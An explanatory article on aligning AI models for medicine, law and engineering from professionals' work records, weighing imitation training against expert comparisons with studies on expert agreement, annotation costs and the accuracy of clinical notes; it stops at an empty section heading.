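# Aligning AI models in medicine, law and engineering from records of expert work

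## What expert records are and how models learn from them

A language model is a program that continues text. Its developers first train it on a very large body of writing, then adjust it to answer questions and carry out tasks the way its users, and the people those users serve, would want. AI researchers call the second stage alignment. In medicine, law and engineering, only people with long training can tell a good answer from a merely plausible one, and their time is expensive. But these professionals already produce a lot of text every day as part of their work. An *expert record* is any document or transcript they produce this way, such as a clinical note, a contract, a drawing or a code change. Aligning a model from expert records means using them to teach the model how the profession works, instead of asking experts to judge the model's answers.

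Professionals rarely wrote those documents to teach. A record shows what a professional did and chose to write down, which may not be what the profession would want a model to do.

### How a language model writes and learns

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the end, repeating this until it picks a marker that means "stop". *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a chain of decisions. The text so far is the situation, and the next token is the action. The effect of the action is completely predictable because the token is simply added to the text. What is missing is a *reward*, a number that scores an answer and that training tries to increase. In Go, the reward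 can come from whether the game was won or lost, but a finished discharge summary has no such built-in result.

One way around the gap is to copy people. Sun and van der Schaar trace the idea to ALVINN, a self-driving system from 1988 that learned to mimic human drivers, because good driving is easier to show than to write down as a formula. The equivalent for language models is *imitation training*, also known as supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts the model to make the experts' text more probable. An expert record used in training as an example of what to do in a given case is called a *demonstration*.

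Suppose a case description ends with a physician's order, "repeat potassium tomorrow", and each word is one token. Before training, the model gives "repeat" a probability of 0.5, "potassium" 0.4 after "repeat", and "tomorrow" 0.1 after "repeat potassium", so the whole order has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise all three probabilities, say to 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, which makes the order six times as probable, at 0.12. In symbols, training maximises the average of log π(a|s) over the demonstrations, where π(a|s) is the model's probability for the expert's token a after the text s. This formula doesn't measure whether repeating the test tomorrow was a good idea.

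The more usual way to align a model is to have people judge its answers. The model writes two answers to the same task, and an expert picks the better one. That judgment is a *comparison*. Developers collect many comparisons and fit a second model, the reward model, whose scores should reproduce them. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

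Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives a 73% chance that an expert prefers A. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. If the expert picks B in the first example, which had a 27% chance, the fitting procedure lowers A's score and raises B's. Adding 10 to both scores changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

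Developers then use the reward model to train the language model by reinforcement learning. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats over many rounds without an expert taking part.

The formula assumes that one score per answer is enough to explain people's choices. If surgeons as a group prefer plan A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. If half of them firmly favour A and the other half firmly favour B, the best fit gives A and B equal scores, just as it would if none of the surgeons had a preference.

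Researchers can also combine the two approaches by working out a reward from demonstrations. The methods that produce this *inferred reward* are called inverse reinforcement learning.

### What professionals write, and for whom

What experts put in a record depends on who they expect to read it. Physicians leave out what any doctor would know when they write for the next doctor on shift, but include what justifies the bill when they have an insurer in mind.

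| Profession | Record | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Clinical note | Colleagues who treat the patient next; also insurers, and a court if the care ends in a dispute |
| Medicine | Order for a drug, test or referral | The pharmacist, laboratory or nurse who carries it out |
| Medicine | Visit transcript | Nobody at first: the speech is for the patient, and the recording is a by-product |
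| Law | Contract | The parties, and a judge or arbitrator if they fall out |
| Law | Brief | The judge, on behalf of one side |
| Law | Hearing transcript | The parties and any court that hears an appeal |
| Engineering | Drawing | The builder or fabricator, and the authority that grants the permit |
| Engineering | Calculation | The engineer who checks it, and the same authority |
| Engineering | Change order | The owner and the contractor, who use it to settle what a change costs and who pays |
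| Engineering | Code change and its review | Teammates who will maintain the software |

These differences matter for training. A lawyer writes a brief to win, so it is an excellent example of advocacy but a poor one of neutral advice. A model trained mostly on briefs gets few examples of what lawyers tell clients in private about the chance of losing. An order shows a decision with almost none of the reasoning. Code reviews are unusually rich because they often include a rejected version, the objection to it and the version the team accepted. Together these provide something close to a comparison without anyone having to pay for one.

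### Norms, defensive practice and local error

Even a record with the right reader mixes several kinds of behaviour. One kind, which a model ought to learn, is the *professional norm*, a way of working that the profession endorses because it serves the patient, the client or the public. For example, a physician asks about allergies before prescribing penicillin, a lawyer tells the court about a binding precedent that hurts the client's case, and an engineer has a colleague independently check a load calculation before issuing the drawing.

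*Defensive practice* is work whose main purpose is to protect the professional from blame or lawsuits. A physician might order a head scan for a trivial bump so that nobody can later fault them for skipping it. A lawyer might write a letter of advice with so many qualifications that the client cannot find the answer. An engineer may add a note telling the contractor to verify every dimension, including those that only the engineer could work out.

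A *local error* is a mistake or unjustified habit that is common in the work of one site, firm, period or person but that the profession does not endorse. For example, clinicians on one ward paste yesterday's examination findings into today's note. A law firm keeps using a template clause that cites a repealed statute. A software team writes code that silently discards error messages because someone found them annoying years ago.

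The text of a record does not show which of these categories it belongs to. The order for a head scan follows a norm if the patient's symptoms meet the accepted criteria, is defensive if the physician was thinking of a lawsuit, and is a local error if the department scans everyone because of an old protocol that nobody withdrew. The order may read the same in all three cases, and imitation training makes the model more likely to produce it in each. Telling the cases apart requires information from outside the order, such as the rest of the chart, the practice of other hospitals, and the profession's written standards.

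### The case for learning from records

*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) makes the fullest argument for demonstrations over comparisons. It lists four problems with comparisons. The labels are noisy, partly because the same model writes both answers, which may differ little. The best results come from querying annotators throughout training, which can be prohibitively expensive. Learning from comparisons also requires an assumption such as Bradley-Terry. Finally, owners of private material may be unable to show it to outside annotators or to a commercial model.

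They argue that demonstrations avoid all four problems. The data is less noisy and of higher quality, experts don't have to keep giving verdicts, training doesn't need the Bradley-Terry assumption, and a hospital or firm can train on its own files without sending them elsewhere. One of their examples is diagnostics or prescriptions that match patients' electronic health records.

Training on existing records avoids querying experts repeatedly, but experts must still spend time working out which records deserve imitation. A hospital can protect privacy during training by keeping the records on site. However, language models can memorise passages of their training text, so releasing the trained model may release some of the records too. Training on demonstrations also replaces an assumption about how people choose with the assumption that the expert did the right thing.

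The argument is weakest on quality. Sun and van der Schaar write that demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise", but they define a demonstration dataset as one that pairs situations with high-quality actions, so the quality comes from their definition and not from their findings. Their experiments use no professional records, only a public collection of general assistant conversations from the AI company Anthropic, sorted into helpfulness and harmlessness. Whether a hospital's notes or a firm's contracts meet the definition will vary from one archive to the next, so the claim needs testing on each archive before anyone relies on it there.

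### The market for work files

In 2026, without waiting for such tests, AI companies began buying internal work files on a large scale. The biggest public example is the archive of Spirit Airlines, an American carrier that shut down in May. *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (Bomey, 2026) reports that Google bought the airline's data for $10 million at a bankruptcy auction in August, beating a $7.5 million bid from the AI hiring company Mercor. The data included about 100 million emails and 500 million chat messages, along with audits, financial databases and project management documents, and Google said it could help improve its products and AI models. *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog essay on the trade in code, reports that a November court filing put the number of emails much higher, at about 1.9 billion.

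On November 17, a federal judge approved Google's purchase of Spirit Airlines' data. Smalley (2026), in *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google*, describes the terms that led the flight attendants' union to withdraw its objection. Google will not receive employees' health data, drug and alcohol test results, identification documents, or safety and disciplinary records, and an independent assessor will review the files after identifying details are removed. These terms are reasonable protections for the staff, but they also make the data harder to audit, since safety and disciplinary records are among the few documents that explicitly record which work went wrong.

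Most sellers are much smaller. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's findings, says that SimpleClosure, a firm that helps startups wind down, has handled more than 150 deals on the data-sales platform it opened in April, and that one founder received roughly $25,000 for a codebase. The Chinese news service 财联社 (Cailian Press), in *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), reports a much higher offer. Mercor offered up to $300,000 for the chats, code history, files and meeting transcripts of Warmly, a startup that had just announced its sale to a larger company, but Warmly's founder declined. The same article reports that one data firm, Protege, had handled deals worth $100 million or more so far in 2026, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025.

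Buyers want these files because they show work in progress, while public text mostly shows finished results. A worked example of troubleshooting might consist of an employee's ticket about a failed login, the engineers' chat about the cause, the email with the solution and the code change that fixed the problem. According to Gizmodo, developers also use such material to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces in which a model practises tasks.

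The market is directly relevant to engineering, at least to software, since the goods on sale include commit histories, review threads, tickets and design documents, according to SmarterArticles. The deals in these reports involve an airline, app developers and startups, but no hospital or law firm. The prices are also weak evidence that the files teach a model good practice. Newsroom America notes that no company has released tests comparing training on such data with the alternatives, and a buyer who wants a model that can finish office tasks may care little whether it works as a careful professional would. Much of the supply comes from companies that closed. Companies close for many reasons unrelated to the quality of their engineering, but the sale of their records is not evidence that the work was good.

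### The order of the work

Anyone aligning a model from expert records should first decide whether collecting comparisons is really impractical. That depends partly on how much experts must be paid and how much they disagree. Even a few comparisons may answer questions that a large archive does not.

If records are still the better choice, the audit should come before training. A model trained on a mixed archive stores the norms and the bad habits in the same parameters, and removing the habits without damaging the norms is much harder than leaving a document out of the training data. The audit has to establish how much of the experts' work the records capture, and which parts of that work reflect norms, defensive practice or local error.

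The model is then trained, either to imitate the experts or with a reward inferred from their records. Evaluation must measure more than how closely the model matches the experts, because a model that has copied their errors will do well on that measure. One additional check is the *altered-case test*, in which evaluators give the model two versions of a case that differ in a single detail, such as the patient's kidney function, and see whether the answer changes as it should. Another is to look at what happened to the patient, the client or the bridge. However, outcome data may have the problem of *selective labels*, where an outcome is known only for cases in which the expert took a particular action. For example, a hospital finds out whether a patient could safely have gone home only if a physician sent the patient home.

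## Deciding whether to collect expert comparisons

The argument for training on records depends partly on the claim that expert comparisons are too noisy and expensive to keep buying. Sun and van der Schaar based that argument on experiments with a general assistant, so they had no figures for the cost or reliability of a lawyer's or physician's verdicts. Other researchers have since measured both, and the results are more favourable to comparisons than the argument assumes.

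### Comparisons and rubric scores in law

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of using a lawyer's time. The lawyer either compared answers or scored a single answer against a *rubric*, a list of criteria that are each worth points. They used 30 tasks from a private collection that the legal AI company Harvey had built to resemble work at large law firms, such as revising an indemnification clause in the client's favour or drafting questions for prospective jurors.

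To know which answer should win each comparison, they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels of quality. The prompt named six qualities (analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance) and told the model to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on all six. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and level, so that no result would depend on one unusually good draft.

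Fifty-one lawyers with a median of ten years' experience judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer saw one answer from each level. The lawyer either picked the better answer in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed, or scored all three answers with a rubric that other legal experts had written. No lawyer used both methods on the same task.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
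| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Single judgments that match the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

To calculate the rank correlation, Yang and colleagues pooled all the judgments on a task, ranked the three levels, and compared that ranking with the intended one. The correlation is 1 if the order is right, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 if the order is reversed. Comparisons produced the right order on most tasks, while rubric scores did little better than a random ranking, which would average 0.

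The rubrics failed mainly because they didn't separate the answers. In about three-quarters of the criterion-by-criterion checks, the answers tied. Better rubrics might close some of the gap, and a rubric also shows why an answer lost points, which a preference alone doesn't. The experiment tested rubrics only for judging answers, not as a training signal.

### Why noisy judgments can be reliable together

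A lawyer who matches the intended order 66.9% of the time isn't much better than chance. The 0.908 comes from pooling judgments. If each lawyer independently picks the better answer with probability 0.669, a majority vote of three lawyers is right 74% of the time, a vote of five 79%, and a vote of 17 about 93%. Yang and colleagues had an average of 17 judgments for each pair of levels on each task, and their pooled rankings put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order.

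Pooling judgments removes only the errors that differ from one judge to the next. If a rubric leaves out what makes one contract summary better than another, collecting more scores will produce the wrong ranking more consistently. Comparisons have the same weakness when most judges share a bias.

Two lawyers judging the same pair of levels on the same task agreed only 55.3% of the time. Independent errors would produce about this much agreement, since two judges who are each right 66.9% of the time agree in 0.669² + 0.331² = 55.7% of cases. But two randomly chosen lawyers would also agree about this often if two-thirds of lawyers always preferred the thorough answer and the rest always preferred the brief one. To tell random errors from consistent differences in preference, researchers have to show the same lawyer the same pair twice.

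### What quality levels made by prompting cannot show

The intended order in this experiment records what the researchers told the model to do. A lawyer with over 30 years in practice found the differences realistic, but nobody independently confirmed that each "excellent" answer was better legal work than the "good" one it was paired with.

Length is the biggest worry, because the answer from the higher level was also the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers to redo 300 of their comparisons. They kept the excellent answer the same but replaced the weaker answer with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The excellent answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

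Suppose being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Then the excellent answer would win an estimated 57.0% of the time at equal length, the midpoint of those two rates, and length would account for about two-thirds of its original advantage over chance. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer answer may cover an exception that a shorter one misses, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they grew. But at 57%, a majority of 17 lawyers would be right only 72% of the time, and getting back to 93% would take roughly 100 lawyers.

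Lawyers with 20 or more years in practice also matched the intended order less often than those with four to seven years, in 55.7% of comparisons against 74.3%. The senior group had only seven members, so this could be chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the levels captured what experienced lawyers value. Claude Opus 4.8, acting as a judge, matched the order 89.0% of the time, so prompting may have created differences that are easier for another model to detect than for a senior lawyer.

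Real drafts also combine strengths and weaknesses in ways these answers didn't. A brief can be thorough but imprecise, and a lawyer comparing it with a short, exact one has to decide whether thoroughness or precision matters more. The experiment is good evidence that lawyers can quickly produce a consistent ranking, but much weaker evidence that the ranking reflects legal quality.

### Why physicians disagree

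If experts disagree because some are stricter than others, the remedy is to choose or calibrate them better. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) checked whether differences in strictness explain physicians' disagreement. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how well models answer health questions. In the data they analysed, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met one criterion. The data contain 60,896 of these yes-or-no verdicts from 186 physicians, who split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. Because the physicians judged one answer at a time against a rubric, the verdicts are only indirect evidence about how they would compare two answers.

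The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion's identity explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. So there were few consistently harsh or lenient graders to remove. Dropping the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points.

The 81.8% includes more than disagreement between physicians. The statistical model had no term for the case itself, so the remainder also includes the ordinary difference between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't. Two physicians judging the same case differed about 22% of the time, which makes the variance within cases half of that, 0.11, out of a total of 0.18. By this rough estimate, disagreement over the same case still accounts for about 60% of all the variation.

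What made a case contentious was more often a gap in the information than a gap in medical knowledge. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by type of uncertainty:

| Type of uncertainty in the conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed | Odds of disagreement compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Only real medical ambiguity | 13.4% | 1.01 |
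| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Perhaps physicians know how to answer when the evidence is unsettled, but make different guesses when they haven't been told whether the patient is pregnant. Whether or not that is the reason, adding the missing details to a case before asking for a verdict is an easy improvement. It won't resolve all the disagreement, because these labels explained only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also had only two graders for 94.1% of the cases, and no physician graded the same case twice. They therefore couldn't separate lasting differences of opinion from verdicts that the same physician would have changed a week later.

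### Agreement depends on the question

Raw agreement can overstate how consistently experts judge, because they sometimes agree by chance. In *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, Floro, Dhorasoo and colleagues (2026) had two legally trained annotators read 1,015 passages from French court decisions and decide whether each one applied a particular article of the Civil Code without naming it. The annotators agreed on 66.6% of the passages, but chance alone would have produced 50% agreement, given how often each of them answered yes. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which here gives (0.666 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.33. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

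Lawyers agree much more when the question is narrower. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025), two lawyers checked pieces of legal reasoning against an explicit list of issues and reached 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also works for more than two judges. In *AIReg-Bench*, Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) got 0.651 when legal experts rated whether descriptions of AI systems complied with the EU's AI Act. Two of the six annotators leaned in opposite directions, and leaving them out would have raised the figure to 0.786. Strict and lenient graders can therefore greatly affect agreement in a panel of six, even if they hardly affect it among 186 physicians.

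Few figures show how well experts agree in engineering, and of the two closest, one is high and the other low. In *SimuVerity* (2026), two experts rated 30 models built in Simulink, software for simulating physical systems, using the specification and simulation results. Their kappa was 0.90. In *Generative AI Assisted Workflows in Architectural Conceptual Design* (2026), eight judges, half of them students, scored architectural drawings for clarity, detail and visual communication. The reliability of their average score, where 1 is perfect, was 0.157 in one round and 0.208 in the other. Whether a simulated system meets its specification is a much more definite question than whether a drawing communicates well. Neither result covers structural calculations or change orders.

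*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the broadest figure for how often experts agree on comparisons. Professionals from 44 occupations, including lawyers and engineers, compared models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The newest models tested date from 2025, so experts may well agree less when comparing the work of today's models. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians chose between medical models' answers and agreed on 59.6% of the comparisons they shared, but they shared only 18.

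Some disagreement is about values, and collecting more votes will not remove it. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reports how 25 physicians chose between clinical actions in 50 cases where values conflict. Pairs of physicians made the same choice in 38% to 82% of the cases, and the group's kappa was 0.244. More votes would measure the split more precisely, but someone at the hospital would still have to decide which priority the model should follow, or whether it should ask the patient to choose.

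### What 1,000 comparisons cost

Pay for this work varies widely. Snorkel AI, the data company that supplied 40 of the lawyers to Yang and colleagues, typically paid them $100 to $150 an hour. The other 11, from large law firms, worked for free, and the researchers valued their time at $1,000 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that in October 2026 recruiters were advertising up to $400 an hour for attorneys and up to $120 for software engineers. A few specialists earn more, judging by the title of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Rates of $125 and $1,000 therefore cover most of the range.

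| Time per comparison | Hours for 1,000 | At $125 an hour | At $1,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.92 minutes (median in the legal experiment) | 32 | $4,000 | $32,000 |
| 4.8 minutes (average over both methods) | 80 | about $10,000 | about $80,000 |
| 20 minutes (recommended maximum) | 333 | $41,667 | $333,333 |
| 60 minutes (long work products) | 1,000 | $125,000 | $1,000,000 |

The median is too optimistic for a budget, because slow judgments raise the total more than quick ones lower it. The lawyers spent 242 hours on about 3,010 timed judgments of both kinds, a mean of 4.8 minutes each. Comparisons were the quicker kind, so 4.8 minutes is a cautious estimate for them. The instructions to the lawyers recommended at most 20 minutes per judgment, but that is about ten times the median, and a budget based on it would be too high. However, each lawyer made three comparisons among the same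 three answers, so a thousand comparisons on a thousand unrelated tasks would involve far more reading.

At 4.8 minutes each, 1,000 comparisons cost less than 1% of what Google paid for Spirit Airlines' files, even at law-firm rates. Whether 1,000 is enough depends on the purpose. If each pair needs 17 votes, 1,000 comparisons settle only about 59 pairs. A reward model can be trained with one vote per pair because it averages over many similar pairs, but training one can take tens of thousands of comparisons. Fifty thousand would cost about $500,000 at the lower rate and $4 million at the higher one, which a leading AI company can afford but most hospitals and engineering firms can't.

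### When comparisons are truly out of reach

Confidentiality rules out outside annotators more often than internal ones, because a hospital's own physicians can usually read its charts and a firm's own lawyers can usually read its files. Using invented cases also avoids the problem. Marino and colleagues found almost no public compliance documents for the AI Act, so they had a model write 120 fictional excerpts, and legal experts gave these a median plausibility rating of 4 out of 5. Comparisons on invented cases can test professional judgment, but they won't show how a model handles the gaps and contradictions in a real file.

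Finding experts is harder in rare specialties. Marino and colleagues found very few people who knew the AI Act and had time to annotate, so they also accepted law students and graduates. Experts from a neighbouring specialty may decline to choose. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three physicians compared simulated patients for realism in 41 scenarios. One, a gastroenterologist, marked 22 scenarios as "comparable", most of them outside gastroenterology. If a field has only a few practitioners and they all wrote the records in the archive, there may be no independent expert to ask.

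Experts need a long time to compare very long work products. Patwardhan and colleagues used tasks that took a professional seven hours on average, and one comparison took over an hour. They collected nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, which comes to about 2,000 hours of expert time per model. A smaller organisation could compare parts of the work, such as one clause or one load calculation, but would miss contradictions between the parts.

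### Why a small set is still worth buying

Even where expert comparisons are too expensive to train on, a few hundred are worth collecting to check the result. AI judges cost almost nothing and can sometimes replace experts, but it takes expert scores to find out whether they can. In *LEXAM*, Fan, Ni and colleagues (2025) had three legal experts score 50 exam answers and found that a panel of AI judges was usually closer to the average of two experts than the third expert was.

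In other tests, the experts' labels revealed disagreement with AI judges. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes four AI judges that approved answers 14 to 32 percentage points more often than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 items. The clinicians approved 52% and 70%, so relying on only one would have given a misleading standard. Agreement among AI judges doesn't show that they agree with people either. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

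The better of two answers can still be wrong, so comparisons alone don't establish which answers are correct. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies how to divide a fixed budget between collecting true answers and collecting comparisons of two AI guesses. It proves that an estimate becomes unreliable if the share of true answers is negligible, and that comparisons are worth adding only when they provide enough information for their price. The theory concerns estimating a statistical quantity, not training a model, but it is still sensible to have experts work out the correct answer in full for some of the cases in a checking set.

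A reasonable procedure for deciding what to buy is as follows.

1. Run a pilot in which three to five experts judge the same 20 or so pairs. Keep the two answers similar in length, time the experts, and show them a few of the pairs again a week later to see how often they contradict themselves.
2. Ask the experts to explain their disagreements. If they assumed different facts, add the facts to the case. If they have different priorities, the organisation has to choose between them. If neither applies, plan for more votes per pair.
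3. Multiply the measured time by the experts' pay and the number of comparisons that training needs. If the total is affordable, buy them, after checking whether revisions in the archive already supply some for free.
4. If it isn't affordable, train on the records and buy a small set for checking. With 50 cases, a measured agreement of 67% between the model's choices and the experts' has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. With 300 cases the margin is about 5 points, and one comparison for each, at 4.8 minutes, costs about $3,000 at the lower rate and $24,000 at the higher.
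5. Keep the checking set out of training, and away from anyone choosing between versions of the model. Once developers have used it to adjust the model, they need to buy a new one.

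## Checking how much of the work the records capture

Professionals write records for particular readers rather than to log everything they did, so an organisation has to find out how closely its records match the work before training on them. A model trained on inaccurate physicians' notes learns to write inaccurate notes, and may learn little about how the physicians treated their patients.

Two rates measure how well a record matches the work. *Accuracy* is the share of recorded items that happened, and *completeness* is the share of what happened that was recorded. If a physician examines five parts of the body and the note lists eight, including four of the five, accuracy is 4/8 = 50% and completeness is 4/5 = 80%. Auditors need both rates because a note that lists every possible examination is complete even if most of them never happened, and a nearly empty note is usually accurate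 even if it omits most of the work.

Calculating either rate requires evidence from outside the record. *Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?*, a systematic review from 2009, gathers studies that checked charts against observers, recordings or the reports of actors posing as patients. In one study, charts captured 83% of blood pressure measurements but only 31% of advice to stop smoking and 29% of alcohol counselling. A single figure for a whole archive would hide differences this large.

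### Things written but not done

*Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared what emergency physicians wrote in their notes with what they did. Observers followed nine residents, licensed physicians still in specialist training, through 180 patient encounters at two hospitals. The observers marked each examination on a checklist while audio recorders captured the conversation. The researchers then checked each note's symptom review, which lists the body systems the physician asked about, and its physical examination.

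| Part of the note | Body systems documented | Confirmed by observation |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom review | 1,961 | 755 (38.5%) |
| Physical examination, verifiable entries only | 1,429 | 760 (53.2%) |

The lower figure is partly due to a stock phrase. In 97 of 177 notes, the physician wrote that all other systems were negative, which the researchers read as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. Without that phrase, observation confirmed 54.2% of the systems listed.

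An unconfirmed entry may still be true. Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed examinations that a physician would notice, and a resident may have gone back to a patient without an observer. But when a symptom could belong to several systems, the researchers counted it in the way that favoured the physician. A study of nine residents from one training programme can't establish a national error rate, but the gap between what they recorded and what observers confirmed is too large to ignore.

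The unconfirmed entries were also concentrated in examinations of particular parts of the body. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, observers could not confirm the documented examination of those areas in 3 of 55 instances (5%), compared with 27 of 33 (82%) for the ears, nose and throat. Excluding a whole note because its ear examination is a bad demonstration could therefore discard a good demonstration of how to examine a painful abdomen.

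The residents in Berdahl and colleagues' study knew that someone was watching them, although they thought the study was about how they spent their time. In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by sending actors to 36 physicians. The actors posed as patients and secretly recorded their visits. The 105 resulting notes contained 181 findings that never took place (1.7 per note) and left out 455 findings (4.3 per note). Nine in ten notes had at least one error.

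### Payment as a motive

The US Medicare programme has tied physicians' pay to their documentation since 1995. Saul Weiner and colleagues worked out what each visit should have cost, first from the physician's note and then from a recording. The note supported a higher bill than the recording for 21 visits and a lower one for only 4. The notes justified billing 40 visits at level 4, the second-highest of five payment levels, while the recordings justified 23. Careless errors alone would probably have raised and lowered bills about equally often.

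Some surgeons say openly that billing shapes their notes. For *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 surgeons and other clinicians at one hospital and observed their department for about 100 hours. One surgeon defined a good note as "one that meets billing requirements; no more, no less!" Another had built the department's templates around those requirements, and included a separate skin examination despite seeing no clinical purpose for it.

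None of this shows how much payment contributes to the inaccuracy. Berdahl and colleagues studied residents at two hospitals to see whether different billing pressures would produce different notes, but each resident documented in much the same way at both. Perhaps residents keep the habit once they have learned it, whatever the local incentive. Medicare announced that its documentation rules for office visits would change in 2021, so a clinic with notes from before and after the change can compare them. Fear of lawsuits also leads clinicians to add text. Outside medicine, lawyers' time entries and engineers' change orders also support claims for payment, which is a reason to check them, though that isn't evidence that they are wrong.

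### Copied text

One surgeon Lee and colleagues interviewed never closes skin with staples, but found a note that described a wound as "closed with staples". The phrase had carried over from another note, and the surgeon had no time to correct it.

*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) measures duplicate text in 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system. A program moved a ten-word window through each note and marked any passage that also appeared, word for word, in an earlier note about the same patient. It marked 50.1% of the text. The share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author. This method can't distinguish deliberate copying from template phrases that reappear at every visit, and it misses a copied sentence if someone has changed a word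 every few words.

Some record systems log the origin of every character, which allows a finer measurement. *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) used such a log to study one hospital's intensive care notes. Between 2017 and 2022, the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% to 56%, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with test results, orders and medication records, and found at least one error in 149 of the notes (86%). One note included a statement, copied from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had had two scans in the previous 24 hours.

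The reviewer checked only copied text, so the 86% doesn't show that copying is less accurate than typing. Notes with more copied text did have more outdated statements, but the correlation was weak (0.22).

Copied text is a problem for imitation training even when it is correct. If a physician writes a plan on Monday and colleagues copy it each day through Friday, the training data contains five demonstrations of one decision. Patients with long stays and stale plans then have more influence on the model than patients who recovered quickly.

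### Things done but not written

Physicians' notes capture medical problems much better than social and emotional ones. *Electronic Health Record Documentation Patterns of Recorded Primary Care Visits* (Prater, Sanchez and colleagues, 2019) examined ten recorded visits by patients with complex conditions. Physicians documented 66 of the 73 chronic conditions discussed (90.4%), but only 11 of the 36 social and emotional topics (30.6%). One patient expected to lose health insurance and prescription coverage. If a physician chooses a cheaper drug for that reason but leaves the reason out of the note, the note appears to show a preference for the cheaper drug.

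Whether a record includes a subject can also depend on who raised it. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024) compared 49 recorded visits to clinics for US veterans with the resulting notes. When clinicians raised psychosocial issues, 92% of notes included them, compared with 45% when patients did. A model trained on such notes therefore gets a less complete record of what patients raise than of what clinicians raise.

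In hospitals, the person who writes the note is often not the one who made the decision. Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds, where a senior surgeon usually leads the discussion and an intern takes notes. Of 1,230 points important enough to affect the patient's progress, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly and 4.1% wrongly, and omitted 28.3%. Accuracy ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% depending on the intern, but didn't improve with the intern's experience or differ detectably between senior surgeons. An archive of ward notes may therefore reflect the interns' note-taking more than the surgeons' judgment.

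### Reasons left out

Treloar and colleagues classed spoken reasoning as a minor point because leaving it out would do the patient little harm as long as the note recorded the decision. The notes omitted 40.6% of minor points. That category included more than reasoning, so the figure is only a rough guide to how often notes leave reasoning out.

Nurses can carry out an order without knowing the reason for it, but a model needs the reason to tell when the order would be wrong. On one ward round, a surgeon wanted a urinary drain removed because every line into the body is an infection risk. The note omitted that general rule and listed the drain as staying in, the opposite of what the surgeon had decided.

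Engineering drawings deliberately leave out the reasons for a design. Suppose an engineer specifies two light beams instead of one heavy beam because the only crane that fits on the site can't lift the heavy one. The drawing shows the two beams but doesn't mention the crane. A model trained on it may specify two beams even on a site with room for a larger crane, where one heavy beam would be cheaper.

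### Cases missing from the archive

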